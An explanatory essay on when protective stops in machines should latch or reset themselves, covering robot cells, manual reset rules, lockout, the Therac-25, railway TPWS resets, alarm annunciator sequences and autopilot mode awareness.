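Robots that share a workspace with people often resume work without a reset. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner measures the distance *d* between the robot and the nearest person. The robot stands still when the person is inside a protective field with its boundary at *d*₀. It runs at its normal speed *v*ₙ when the person is beyond a warning field that ends at *d*₁. Between the two boundaries the speed rises in a straight line:

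*v* = *v*ₙ × (*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀).

If *d*₀ is 1 metre and *d*₁ is 3 metres, a person 2 metres away slows the robot to half speed. The formula has no latch, because the speed depends only on where the person is now.

One argument for letting a machine restart automatically is that manual resets slow production. In the factory trial reported in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), safety monitoring added 11 per cent to total production time compared with running without interventions. If people enter a cell dozens of times a shift, walking to the reset button each time would add more, and would tempt staff to bypass the scanner.

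The safety argument for restarting without a manual reset is stronger here than it was for the heater. Closing the valves makes the gas pressure fall, but stopping the robot doesn't make a person leave the cell, and the scanner directly detects the person whose presence made movement dangerous. The argument depends on the sensor, because a light curtain detects only that somebody is crossing a line. Once a person has walked through it and is standing beside the robot, the beams are clear again, just as they would be if the cell were empty. The humanoid's cell therefore needed a manual reset, whereas a scanner that covers the whole floor may make one unnecessary.

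SICK's *sBot Stop* (2019), the manual for a robot safety system, similarly distinguishes protective stops from emergency stops. After a protective stop, the kind a scanner triggers, reset and restart may be automatic or manual, depending on the robot and the risk assessment. After an emergency stop, both must be manual. This is reasonable because somebody may press an emergency stop for any reason, and no sensor can detect whether that reason has gone.

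Even with a scanner, the heater's cycle can come back. The factory trial used a stop zone that shrinks as the robot slows down, with a radius of

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *C* + *z*ᵣ + *z*ₛ,

where *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*ᵣ and *t*ₛ the reaction and stopping times, *b* the braking distance, *C* a safety margin, and the last two terms allow for errors in position. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, a robot moving at 1 metre a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 0.2 metres, and 0.3 metres for the margin and errors together. *S* is then 1.24 metres. Once the robot is stationary, its speed, stopping time and braking distance are all zero, and *S* shrinks to 0.46 metres. Somebody standing 1 metre away is inside the zone of the moving robot but outside the zone of the stopped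 one. If the stop released as soon as the person was outside the zone, the robot would start, stop and start again beside someone who had not moved. A designer can prevent this by releasing the stop only when the person is outside the zone for full speed.

### Ice and hydrogen

Kenexis also describes a chemical plant in Ohio whose shutoff valves had manual reset latches. After a trip, each valve stayed shut until an operator walked out and lifted its handle, which also made the operator look at the equipment before restarting it. During an ice storm, freezing rain coated the handles and held them in the running position. The storm then brought down the power lines, so the pumps stopped while the heaters kept firing. The protective system, which had backup power, signalled the shutoff valves to close, but they did not move. The operators reached a safe state by using the ordinary control system's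 valves, and the company later removed all the manual latches.

The storm prevented the *trip*, not the reset, so it is an argument against exposing latches to weather that can jam every one in the plant at once, not an argument for automatic release. A latch inside the protective computer avoids that problem, and an operator can still release it by hand from the control room, as is now the most common practice for valves. The operator then doesn't have to go near the equipment, which is safer when there is a danger of explosion but a drawback when something there needs inspecting.

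Kenexis illustrates the case for automatic release with an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen on either side of a membrane. If the hydrogen pressure rises too far, hydrogen can push through the membrane and form an explosive mixture with the oxygen, so the protective system opens a vent to the air. But if the vent stays open after the pressure has fallen, air can flow back in and form an explosive mixture on the hydrogen side. The vent has to close before that happens, and waiting for a person to reset it could be fatal. Kenexis considers such cases rare, somewhere between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, and suggests asking whether the final element can stay in its safe position indefinitely without creating a new hazard.

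Under Heil's distinction, closing the vent automatically counts as controlling the protective action and need not be a return to normal. The designer can close the vent and still latch off the electric current that produces the hydrogen, so that production resumes only when a person resets the latch. If the pressure rises again, the vent reopens.

### Circuit breakers in software

In software, a *circuit breaker* is code that stops one program from calling another that keeps failing. Suppose an online shop asks a separate service for delivery prices. After five failures in a row, the breaker opens, and for the next 30 seconds the shop shows a standard price without calling the service. The breaker then lets one request through as a test. If it succeeds, normal calls resume, and if it fails, the breaker waits another 30 seconds.

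The shop has to call the service to check whether the fault has gone. A passive reading like the heater's would not show this, because a service that nobody calls produces no failures. If an engineer would take ten minutes to respond, the breaker sends at most about 20 probes in that time, and each failed probe briefly delays a customer. A manual reset would leave every customer with the standard price for those ten minutes, even if the service had recovered after one minute.

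The same breaker would be dangerous in front of a payment service. A payment request may time out after the bank has already taken the money, and each probe could then charge somebody twice. The programmer could use a harmless probe, such as a status check, but a service that answers status checks may still be unable to process payments. The fired heater has no harmless probe, because admitting gas to see what happens is itself hazardous.

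### When a stop may reset itself

Automatic release needs a reading that clears because the hazard has gone, and that would have cleared even without the stop. The heater's gas pressure does not meet this requirement, and neither does a stop zone that shrinks when the robot slows down. Where no such reading exists, a probe can replace it if a failed probe does no serious harm. The sensors must also cover everything a person would otherwise check before a reset. An area scanner can do this if the only concern is whether somebody is in the cell, but not if a robot may have dropped a part or damaged its gripper.

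There must also be a reason to accept the remaining risk, such as a hazard that grows while the equipment is stopped, or interruptions so frequent that people would bypass a manual reset. If a plant trips once in five years, a few minutes' wait for an operator hardly matters.

Finally, a wrong release must do little harm before the protection acts again, even when the harm from every repeat is added up. Many faults on overhead power lines are brief, such as a lightning strike or a branch that touches the wire and falls away, so a breaker called a recloser restores the current automatically after a short pause. But if the wire is lying on the ground, each attempt makes it live again. The recloser therefore makes only a few attempts before it locks open, and after that a person has to close it.

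## Reset and restart as two separate human acts

When only a person can release a latch, safety depends on what that person does before pressing the reset button. The designer intended them to look for the cause of the stop and check that nobody is in the way. If they press at once, the latch has only delayed the restart by a few seconds. Engineers have therefore written rules for the button, its wiring and its position to make people more likely to check before they press.

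### The conditions for a manual reset

ISO 13849-1 contains these rules for machinery. DGUV's *Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), a guidance sheet from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, quotes the reset clause from the 2006 edition. A machine needs a manual reset only if the risk assessment calls for one. DGUV says that in practice this means machines with interlocked guards and machines with light curtains or pressure mats that a person can get behind.

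Take a robot that stacks boxes on pallets inside a fence. Opening the gate trips the robot, and the trip latches.

The reset must have its own manually operated device within the safety-related part of the controls. If closing the gate also released the latch, a passing colleague could push the gate shut and reset the robot with someone still inside.

The logic may accept a reset only when all safety functions and safeguards are working. Suppose the cell also has a light curtain where full pallets leave, and the curtain's receiver has failed. The gate that caused this trip is shut again, but a reset would let the robot run with that opening unguarded.

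The reset must not by itself start any movement or create a hazard. People sometimes press a reset button just to see whether a red light will go out, and they don't expect a machine's arm to swing round.

The reset must also be a deliberate action. That rules out a program that clears old trips at the start of each shift, and it is a good reason to recess the reset button so that an elbow or a stack of boxes can't press it.

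After the reset, the controls may accept a separate start command. This adds to the rule against movement, because a reset that commands no movement can still let an old command through. If the gate opened in the middle of a cycle, the robot's controller may still be holding its command to run, and the arm then moves once the latch releases. The controls therefore have to drop the old command and wait for a new one. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, the documentation for a ready-made block of emergency stop logic, leaves this to the machine's designer, warning that a separate start may be necessary after the reset, depending on the risk analysis and on where the reset signal goes.

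Between reset and restart, the machine is stationary but ready to move, and it may look just as it did while tripped. ISO 14118 (2017), the standard on unexpected start-up, recommends that machines indicate such states, for example with "waiting for a start command".

The last condition in the 2006 text is that the reset takes effect only when the person lets go of the button.

### A button taped down

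A worker tired of resetting the robot might tape the button down. If the logic responds to the button's position, the latch releases as soon as the gate shuts, as it would if the button jammed. If the logic responds only to the release of the button, a taped button does nothing, and the robot stays tripped until somebody removes the tape.

Let *R* be the reset signal on the present scan and *R*′ the signal on the scan before. The logic can detect a press or a release by comparing them:

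press = *R* and not *R*′

release = *R*′ and not *R*.

Either expression can replace *R* in the latch equation. The table shows what happens while the robot is tripped, the gate is shut and the logic is waiting for a reset.

| Event | Logic responds to position | Logic responds to a press | Logic responds to a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody taped the button down before the trip | Latch releases | Latch holds | Latch holds |
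| The tape then comes loose | Latch has already released | Latch holds | Latch releases |
| A damaged cable feeds a steady signal into the reset wire | Latch releases | Latch releases | Latch holds |
| Electrical interference causes a brief pulse | Latch releases | Latch releases | Latch releases |

Responding to the button's position is clearly the worst choice, but responding to the press and responding to the release each fail in a case that the other handles. DGUV's 2015 sheet examines these faults for presses and releases, and concludes that the direction matters less than whether the logic evaluates the change properly and detects faults. Protecting the cable makes the third event unlikely, and filtering deals with the fourth. The logic can also reset on the press and then wait for the release before it allows a start, which exposes a stuck button immediately.

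The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 no longer requires a manual reset to take effect when the reset button is released. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the signal change must be monitored to prevent foreseeable misuse, but it can be in either direction. DGUV mentions no other change to the manual reset, though designers must now also specify the conditions that permit a restart for each safety function.

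Some manufacturers were already using the press. Schneider Electric's block does, and Schneider Electric documents this as a departure from the standard's requirement for a release. ABB adds a note to the 2015 edition's reset clause that a press is just as good. Phoenix Contact's *Additional signal sequence diagrams* shows a block that an engineer can set to respond to either a press or a release, and that can also monitor how long the reset signal lasts.

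### Where the button goes

These electronics cannot tell whether anybody is inside the fence, because the gate switch detects only that the gate is shut. The person at the reset button has to check by looking, so the button belongs outside the danger zone, in a safe place with a good view of it. *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*, an article by the gate-lock manufacturer Fortress Safety, takes this advice from ISO 13849. A button within reach of somebody inside the cell would also let that person remove their own protection.

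A reset from a distant office is questionable for the same reason. The 2023 edition adds a subsection on remote access, which must be limited by default to prevent harm to unnoticed people in the danger zone.

Large cells often have corners that no one can see from outside, so the standard suggests a second reset button inside the zone. A worker who has cleared a jam behind the robot checks the hidden area, presses the inner button, walks out, shuts the gate and presses the outer one. The controls accept a start command only if both presses come within a set time of each other. The inner button is there so that someone has to look behind the robot, and the time limit prevents cases where a press at nine in the morning could still count at noon, after other people had been in. If the walk takes 10 seconds, a 20-second limit leaves some margin but little time for anyone to slip in unnoticed.

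Someone could still be left inside if two people go in together and the one who presses the inner button assumes that the other has left. Fortress Safety offers electronic badges in place of buttons. These can confirm that the same person carried out both steps, but not that this person was alone.

ISO 14118 also requires a warning signal and a delayed start where the operator can't see every danger zone from the control station, or sensors can't rule out that someone is there. The delay must be long enough for people to get out or prevent the start, for instance with an emergency stop. If the far corner is 12 metres from the gate and a person walks at 1.5 metres a second, getting out takes 8 seconds, plus a second or two to react. A 5-second delay would be enough only with an emergency stop button near the corner.

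### Lockout

During a repair, an electrician may be behind a cabinet and two fitters underneath a conveyor, each out of sight of the others, so no single person can judge when it is safe to start the machine. *Lockout* therefore gives each of them a padlock. They turn off the main switch, and each person fastens their padlock to it, usually through a hasp with several holes, and keeps the key. Nobody can turn the switch back on until every lock is removed.

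Any one of three people can stop the machine by pressing an emergency stop, but it can restart only after all three have removed their locks. The locks hang on the switch, so the fitters have to come out from under the conveyor before the machine can restart.

A padlock on the main switch protects against a mistaken reset and against other causes of unexpected start-up that ISO lists, including a fault in the control system, an accidental touch on a sensor, and power that returns after an interruption. A latch in the control logic blocks only the commands that pass through that logic, whereas an open main switch cuts off the supply. Besides locking the switch, workers also have to release or restrain stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised load. They then verify that the machine is dead, for example by measuring, which also reveals whether they locked the wrong switch.

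Lockout is weakest when a worker goes home with the key. The employer then needs a way to remove the lock, which should start with finding out where the worker is. If a supervisor instead cuts off any lock left at the end of a shift, the restart no longer depends on everyone's consent.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died and others were seriously injured.

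*The Operator Interface*, a supplement to the article, describes the machine's two kinds of stop. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", used for faults considered less serious, the operator could press "P" for "proceed" to resume treatment with the same settings. The machine allowed this up to five times before it suspended treatment automatically. So after a pause, one key served as both reset and restart, and nobody had to check anything in between.

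The screen did not help operators decide what to do. Some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) memorandum, written after one of the accidents, noted that the operator's manual did not mention these codes and that the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down five seconds into a patient's twenty-fourth treatment. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the screen showed "NO DOSE" and a treatment pause, so the operator followed standard procedure and pressed the proceed key, expecting the machine to deliver the dose this time.

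Pauses were also very common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to doses that were too low. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. If there are 40 pauses a day on 250 working days a year, and one pause in 10,000 follows an overdose, an operator meets one dangerous pause a year and 9,999 for which "P" is the right key. Operators can't be expected to stay alert at that rate unless the dangerous pause looks different from the others.

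It may not have looked different. The FDA memorandum pointed out that the program did not tell the operator when the ion chambers, which measure the radiation, had reached the limit of their range. Beyond that limit, their readings no longer show what dose the patient has received.

A full reset took more effort, but effort alone would not have revealed an overdose either. The machine's data entry shows how easily such effort loses its purpose. Operators set up the treatment by hand in the room and then typed the same values at the console. The computer compared the two and blocked the treatment if they didn't match. When operators complained that the typing took too long, the manufacturer let them copy the values by pressing the return key. Operators could then complete the entry with a quick run of key presses, and the comparison could no longer catch a mistake in the hand settings. This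 change contributed to several of the accidents.

On 3 February 1987 the manufacturer, AECL, announced a set of corrections to its customers. Leveson and Turner describe one as essentially a hardware interlock, a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software is doing. Another was an independent sensor for the position of the turntable, which moves equipment in and out of the beam. The circuit limits the harm before anyone has to decide whether to press a key, which is better than relying on the judgement of someone who has seen forty false alarms that day.

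### Reset and continue

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) automatically brakes a train that passes a red signal fitted with the equipment. The industry finished installing it in 2003, and it eventually covered about 13,000 signals. A driver can reset TPWS from the cab, but is supposed to speak to the signaller, who controls the signals and points, before driving on. The equipment does not enforce this. Railway staff call it "reset and continue" when a driver resets TPWS and drives on without speaking to the signaller.

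*Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey, 18 August 2006* (2007), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes one such case. A freight driver with 36 years' experience had stopped too close to his signal, on a gantry above him, to see it from his seat. When the signal for the next platform turned green for a passenger train, he took it for his own and moved off. TPWS stopped him 35 metres past his red signal. Less than a minute later, he removed and reinserted a key to reset the system and drove on along the route set for the passenger train. The passenger train's driver had already noticed the danger and braked while still in the platform. The signaller couldn't call the freight driver directly because the locomotive lacked the right radio, so he turned the next available signal red. The freight train stopped there, 1,650 yards (about 1.5 kilometres)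 past its own red signal. It had run through and slightly damaged a set of points, but no one was hurt.

The driver knew that TPWS had stopped him. He had experienced two false activations at Purley before and believed this was another. Two other drivers from the same freight company reset TPWS and continued that year, for different reasons. At Newport in May, the driver missed the flashing light on the TPWS panel and never considered that TPWS had applied the brakes. At Reading in July, the driver realised he had passed a red signal, but thought he should move his train somewhere safer.

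RAIB counted 22 cases since July 2001, 18 with passenger operators and four with freight operators. Four of the last fifty TPWS interventions at signals (8 per cent) ended this way. The sample is small, so the underlying rate could plausibly have been from about 2 to 19 per cent. Even the lower figure is high for a step that cancels the protection just after a real demand.

The industry had begun a review in 2004, after a series of earlier cases. Much of the work that followed concerned the display. *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS*, a project by the railway's safety body, RSSB, that ended in 2007, tested a prototype control unit in simulation. Drivers correctly diagnosed why the brakes had come on 92 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent. Further RSSB projects developed panel options and, in 2010, sounds for a display with three indicator lights. The Train Protection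 Strategy Group's draft *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015) makes this display standard on new trains. It also calls for operators to assess whether to modify existing displays and to keep reviewing driver training.

A clearer panel would have helped the Newport driver most. It might have persuaded the Purley driver that the intervention was genuine, but the Reading driver had already made the correct diagnosis. The simulation measured diagnosis, not what drivers do next on a real line. In 2015 the strategy group still estimated the remaining risk on the assumption that the reset and continue problem had been resolved, though it acknowledged that some cases were still occurring.

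A rule that requires somebody's permission also has to make clear whose, because a driver can call the signaller and still get permission from someone else. *Operational incident following signal passed at danger, Bethnal Green, 8 April 2018* describes a driver who passed a red signal and then spoke to the signaller for nearly nine minutes. The signaller told him to stay where he was, but soon afterwards a controller at the train company gave him authority to continue to the next station.

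### The cost of a reset

In these cases the reset was too easy, but making it harder has a drawback. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people avoid an emergency stop if it causes a costly interruption and a slow restart, and instead let the process run or find a way around the problem.

The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Let *p* be the operator's estimate of the chance that something is really wrong, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping and resetting. An operator who weighs these up will stop only if

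*p* × *H* > *C*, that is, if *p* > *C* / *H*.

If the harm would cost £10,000 and a stop costs £200 in lost production, the operator stops the machine on suspecting a 2 per cent chance of harm. If a slow reset raises the cost of a stop to £2,000, the operator waits until the suspected chance is 20 per cent. ISO wants people to press an emergency stop without considering the consequences, but an expensive reset gives them a reason to weigh the cost first.

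Herrmann's main example is a truck's brake assistant, which brakes unnecessarily when cars merge closely in front. Some drivers switch it off where cars merge and then forget to switch it on again, though Herrmann offers no measurements of how often this happens. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has.

The timer works for the truck because it restores a protection. Herrmann's other example is a driver who interrupts automatic parking while a group of small children passes. If a timer ended that interruption, the car would start moving again, perhaps with a child still behind it. The same button is therefore safe for the truck but dangerous for parking, where the driver should have to look and then press "resume".

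Some stops can still require less effort. Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention by the mental effort they take, from a simple pause to changes that affect several processes at once, though he derived them from theory and has not tested them. Where full isolation is unsuitable for frequent short interventions, ISO requires machine designers to provide automatic functions that prevent an unexpected start, so that technical difficulties don't lead operators to use hazardous methods. A worker straightening a box can then use a monitored stop, while a fitter replacing a motor uses a padlock.

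The Therac-25 also had graded stops, and the lighter grade let operators continue after faults they could not interpret. A light reset is reasonable only if the operator can tell that the cause was minor. Operators cannot judge this from how often a fault occurs, and frequent pauses make a serious fault harder to notice.

The other reply to Herrmann is to make the effort of a reset serve as a check. Retyping a patient's data takes time and reveals nothing about the dose already given, whereas walking behind the robot to press the inner button takes time but puts the worker where a trapped colleague would be visible. At Purley, the driver telephoned the signaller from the next signal and realised his mistake as soon as the signaller told him about it. If TPWS had accepted a reset only with a code read out by the signaller, the driver would have had to make that call a mile earlier, before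 running through the points. Such a code would also delay trains after false activations, and it would fail as a check if the signaller gave it out without asking questions. It also depends on someone being able to find out what went wrong, which is far from certain when the fault lies inside an AI model.

DGUV reports that a new subsection in the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat safety functions, and to consider early on whether a function is practical in daily use. For a reset, that means removing every step that gives the person no information. If the palletising robot trips a dozen times a shift because boxes arrive crooked, straightening the boxes will improve safety more than lengthening the reset procedure.

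## Alarm displays and whether operators notice them

People have to notice a trip before they can investigate it. The freight driver at Newport missed the flashing light on his TPWS panel, so he reset the system without knowing what had stopped his train. Control rooms try to prevent this with *annunciators*, which use labelled lights or windows and a horn to alert operators to changes of state. For example, a window labelled "LOW OIL PRESSURE" lights up when the pressure falls below a set limit.

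Manufacturers generally follow ISA-18.1, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA) whose current edition is *Annunciator Sequences and Specifications* (2024). ISA began work on the subject in 1955 and published the first full standard in 1979. Most alarm windows moved to computer screens in the 1980s and 1990s, according to ISA's *Revision of Annunciator Sequences and Specifications Standard*, and some panel makers went out of business. Panels have since become popular again, especially for safety alarms. The new edition covers software annunciators and computer displays as well as panels (ISA, 2024).

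### Three alarm sequences

A *sequence* is the series of steps that an alarm window and its horn go through after a fault. The three basic sequences are A (automatic reset), M (manual reset) and R (ringback). All three have an acknowledge button. ISA's *Annunciator Sequences and Specifications* (1979) defines acknowledging as the action that indicates recognition of a new alarm. Acknowledging silences the horn and changes the light, but does nothing to the plant. M and R also have a button for *alarm reset*, which darkens the window once the fault has gone but does not release a trip.

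The table follows the diagrams in MTL's *SmartAlarm Instruction Manual* (2018), the manual for an annunciator built to the 1979 edition.

| Situation | A: automatic reset | M: manual reset | R: ringback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Dark, silent | Dark, silent | Dark, silent |
| New fault, not yet acknowledged | Flashing, horn | Flashing, horn | Fast flashing, horn |
| Acknowledged, fault still present | Steady, silent | Steady, silent | Steady, silent |
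| Acknowledged, fault gone | Dark, silent | Steady, silent | Slow flashing, optional pulsing tone |
| Operator presses alarm reset, fault gone | (no such button) | Dark, silent | Dark, silent |

Suppose a compressor's oil pressure drops for two seconds at three in the morning. One operator is in the control room, and another is out in the plant.

| Time | Event | A | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
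| 03:00:00 | The oil pressure falls below its limit | Flashing, horn | Flashing, horn | Fast flashing, horn |
| 03:00:02 | The pressure recovers | Flashing, horn | Flashing, horn | Fast flashing, horn |
| 03:01 | The first operator presses acknowledge | Dark, silent | Steady, silent | Slow flashing, pulsing tone |
| 03:02 | The second operator returns | Dark, silent | Steady, silent | Slow flashing, pulsing tone |

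All three sequences *lock in* the alarm, so it keeps flashing until somebody acknowledges it, even though the pressure has recovered. Once it is acknowledged, sequence A shows nothing on the panel, so the second operator can find out about the drop only from a colleague or an event log. M and R both leave a light on, but M's steady light looks the same whether the pressure is still low or has recovered, so the second operator has to check a gauge. R's light flashes slowly to show that the pressure is back to normal.

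Sequence A is adequate for an overfull tank if operators need to know about the level only while it is high. It is a poor choice for a trip, because the reading that caused the trip often returns to normal within seconds. GE's industrial controller manual, *C30 Controller System*, recommends a latched display (sequence M without the horn) for brief signals such as trips.

Some options remove the visible trace of a brief alarm. Dwyer Instruments' *AN24 & AN28 Annunciators Instruction Manual* (2020) describes a "no lock-in" option, available on every sequence. With it, a window on sequence A would have gone dark at 03:00:02, and an operator who looked up at the sound of the horn would have seen nothing. Products with the same sequence letter can also differ. Another GE manual, *D90 Plus Line Distance Protection System*, describes its display as conforming to type R, but in its state table a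 brief alarm goes straight to "normal" if the operator acknowledges it after the fault has gone. In MTL's version, the window would start its slow flashing. A buyer can check how a product behaves in a minute by simulating a two-second fault.

### Acknowledging an alarm and resetting a trip

After the fired heater trips, an operator might press four buttons, which acknowledge the alarm, reset the alarm window, reset the trip, and begin the start-up sequence. The first two affect only the display. The third releases the latch that keeps the gas valves closed.

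If one button both acknowledges the alarm and resets the trip, the operator can release the latch just by silencing the horn. By the time the operator reaches the button, the closed valves have lowered the measured pressure and the demand has gone, so pressing the button releases the latch even though nobody has looked at the regulator. A few seconds earlier, with the pressure still high, pressing it would only have silenced the horn, so the button's effect depends on a reading the operator may not have checked.

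A separate start command would keep the heater from relighting at once, but the panel would no longer show a trip, and the heater would seem ready to start to the next person who looked. People also press a button quickly if it stops a loud noise, which is harmless for an acknowledgement but not for a reset.

The D90 has a single "Ack/Reset" button for its alarm windows. The risk is smaller because, according to the manual, both of the button's functions concern only the alarms. Still, an impatient operator who presses twice may acknowledge an alarm with the first press and, if the fault clears between presses, erase the ringback with the second.

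### Which alarm came first

Suppose a compressor loses oil pressure and trips. The gas flow stops, the pressure downstream falls, and two machines that need the gas also trip. Ten seconds later, twelve alarm windows are lit, and eleven of them show consequences of the lost oil pressure. An operator who restarts the compressor without restoring its oil supply may ruin the bearings.

*First-out* indication, which some manufacturers call first-up, marks the first alarm in a group. The standard has three versions.

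| | First alarm | Later alarms | After the operator acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Flashing, horn | Steady, no new sound | All steady |
| F2 | Flashing, horn | Steady, horn | All steady |
| F3 | Intermittent flashing, horn | Fast flashing, horn | First flashes slowly, the rest are steady |

With F1 and F2, acknowledging removes the mark. An operator who acknowledges immediately to stop the horn can no longer tell which of the twelve windows lit first. One remedy is a separate silence button that stops the horn without changing the lights. Another is to keep the mark after acknowledgement, as F3 does. The US military's design criteria, *UFC 3-430-11*, require the first-out light to keep flashing in a different pattern while the others become steady.

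MTL advises against combining first-out with automatic reset, because the panel may not show the true order of events. For example, if low oil pressure stops a compressor and a standby pump then restores the pressure, the oil window goes dark once somebody has acknowledged it, and only the windows for the consequences stay lit. Yet Dwyer Instruments lists this combination as one of the two most common sequences and uses it as the factory setting on its annunciators.

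Even a correct first-out light shows only which signal reached the annunciator first, and that may not be the cause. MTL's annunciator lets an engineer delay each alarm by up to 65 seconds, so that brief fluctuations don't set it off. Suppose the oil alarm has a delay of 5 seconds, the flow alarm has almost none, and the compressor trips 2 seconds after the oil pressure falls. The panel then shows the flow alarm as first, even though the drop in oil pressure caused the loss of flow. Slow sensors have the same effect.

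### Floods, shelving and suppression

A dozen alarms in ten seconds is a small example of an *alarm flood*, a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Engineers often define a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. With ten alarms in that time, the operator has a minute for each, but with 200, only 3 seconds.

ISA-18.2 covers the management of alarm systems in process plants, and IEC 62682 is the international standard based on it. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response (Siemens, 2021). A condition that requires no action from the operator should not trigger an alarm. HSE likewise wants no alarms for matters that don't deserve the operator's attention.

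The standards distinguish several ways to keep an alarm from the operator. In *shelving*, the operator temporarily suppresses an alarm, for example because a loose cable keeps setting it off. The suppression should end automatically after a set time. *Suppression by design* follows rules that engineers have written in advance. Low flow is expected when a compressor is stopped, so the system can suppress the low-flow alarm until the compressor restarts. When a tank passes its "high" limit and then its "very high" limit, the second alarm can replace the first. Maintenance staff can also take an alarm *out of service* while they repair its sensor.

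The danger is that a shelved or suppressed alarm will not return when it becomes relevant again, so HSE asks for controls that return it to service. Hiding an alarm that belongs to a protective function is a kind of bypass.

Some annunciators shelve alarms automatically. On MTL's, an engineer can set a maximum number of events for a given period, and the system shelves any input that exceeds it and records a message. This helps with a loose cable, which can quickly fill the event log. But the heater without a latch would reopen its valves and trip again every 20 seconds. With a limit of ten events in five minutes, the annunciator would shelve the heater's alarm in the fourth minute, while the heater kept cycling. Repetition alone can't distinguish a bad cable from a dangerous process, so the message about the shelving has to reach somebody who can investigate.

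An override may not fit the definition of an alarm, because the operator may have no action to take. For example, a plant may stay tripped for two days while staff wait for a spare part. If the trip counted as an alarm during that time, it would be one of the standing alarms that HSE wants plants to monitor, but the panel still has to show it. ISA-18.1 allows this because it does not restrict annunciators to conditions that qualify as alarms. A trip can sound the horn when it happens and then remain on the panel as a silent status light.

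### One demand in ten

According to HSE's planning figures, an operator who has to act on an alarm fails one time in ten in the typical case and one time in a hundred in the best case. With 20 such alarms a year, that means two failures a year in the typical case and one every five years in the best case.

The typical figure is an assumption, and HSE offers no experiment to support it. Both figures cover noticing the alarm, understanding it and doing the right thing in time, and a brighter light helps only with noticing.

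A plant that claims a failure probability below one in ten must treat the alarm system and its operator as one safety system with a specified integrity level. In that case EEMUA 191, an industry guide that HSE recommends, requires the alarm to be independent of the control system, have the highest priority and stay on view for as long as it is active. The operator needs training in a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. Much of the tenfold improvement therefore has to come from preparation before the alarm sounds. Few of these conditions hold for a person who supervises an AI agent and has to work out from an unfamiliar message what has gone wrong.

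### Pilots and their mode displays

On an airliner's main flight display, short text labels show which autopilot modes are active, and these labels change without a horn. Pilots need to know which modes are active because an altitude limit that applies in one mode may have no effect in another. Some mode changes happen without any action by the pilot.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment by Boeing, NASA, and Sarter and Wickens of the University of Illinois. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter as the second pilot. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and afterwards tested how well they understood the automation.

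The flight included events that required pilots to keep track of the modes, such as a late change of runway and instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed route. The experimenters also artificially changed a mode label three times, twice for pitch and once for the automatic throttle, to see whether the pilots would notice.

The team's results, published in 2007, showed that the pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode labels. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected had become active, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they noticed a label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. The team attributed these failures partly to displays that made the automation hard to observe and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Other eye-tracking research has also found that crews rely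 little on the mode labels and keep track of the autopilot in various other ways.

Pilots have good reason to watch speed and altitude, which show what the aircraft is actually doing, just as a flow meter shows whether a valve has closed. But these readings reveal a wrong mode only after it has begun to affect the flight. The artificial changes were also a harsh test, because the mode label changed while the aircraft continued as before, so a pilot who trusted the other instruments had no reason to look at the label. Pilots who failed to check a mode they had just selected have a weaker excuse, because they knew that a change was due and where it would appear.

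A person can fail to look at a display, look at it without noticing what it shows, or notice without understanding. A horn or a flashing light helps with the first two problems, but understanding depends on what the person knows about the system. The pilots in this experiment were professionals who flew only this aircraft.

### Automation that acts without announcing itself

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) is about automation that acts on a false model of its surroundings, in ways that would be appropriate if the model were right. The automation is "strong" because it has the authority to act by itself, and "silent" because people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next.

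Their main example is MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor gave a false reading, the program pushed the nose down for up to 10 seconds, paused for 5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the reading lasted. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Before the first, pilots did not know that MCAS existed. An alert meant to show when the aircraft's sensors disagreed was not working on about 80 per cent of the fleet.

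Knowing that automation has taken over is of limited use to operators who have no effective way to stop it, so a better display would have helped the first crew most. The second crew flew after Boeing had issued a procedure for switching off the electric trim motor, which MCAS used, and turning a wheel by hand. At the aircraft's speed, the forces on the tail were too great for the wheel to work. The only alternative was to switch the motor back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

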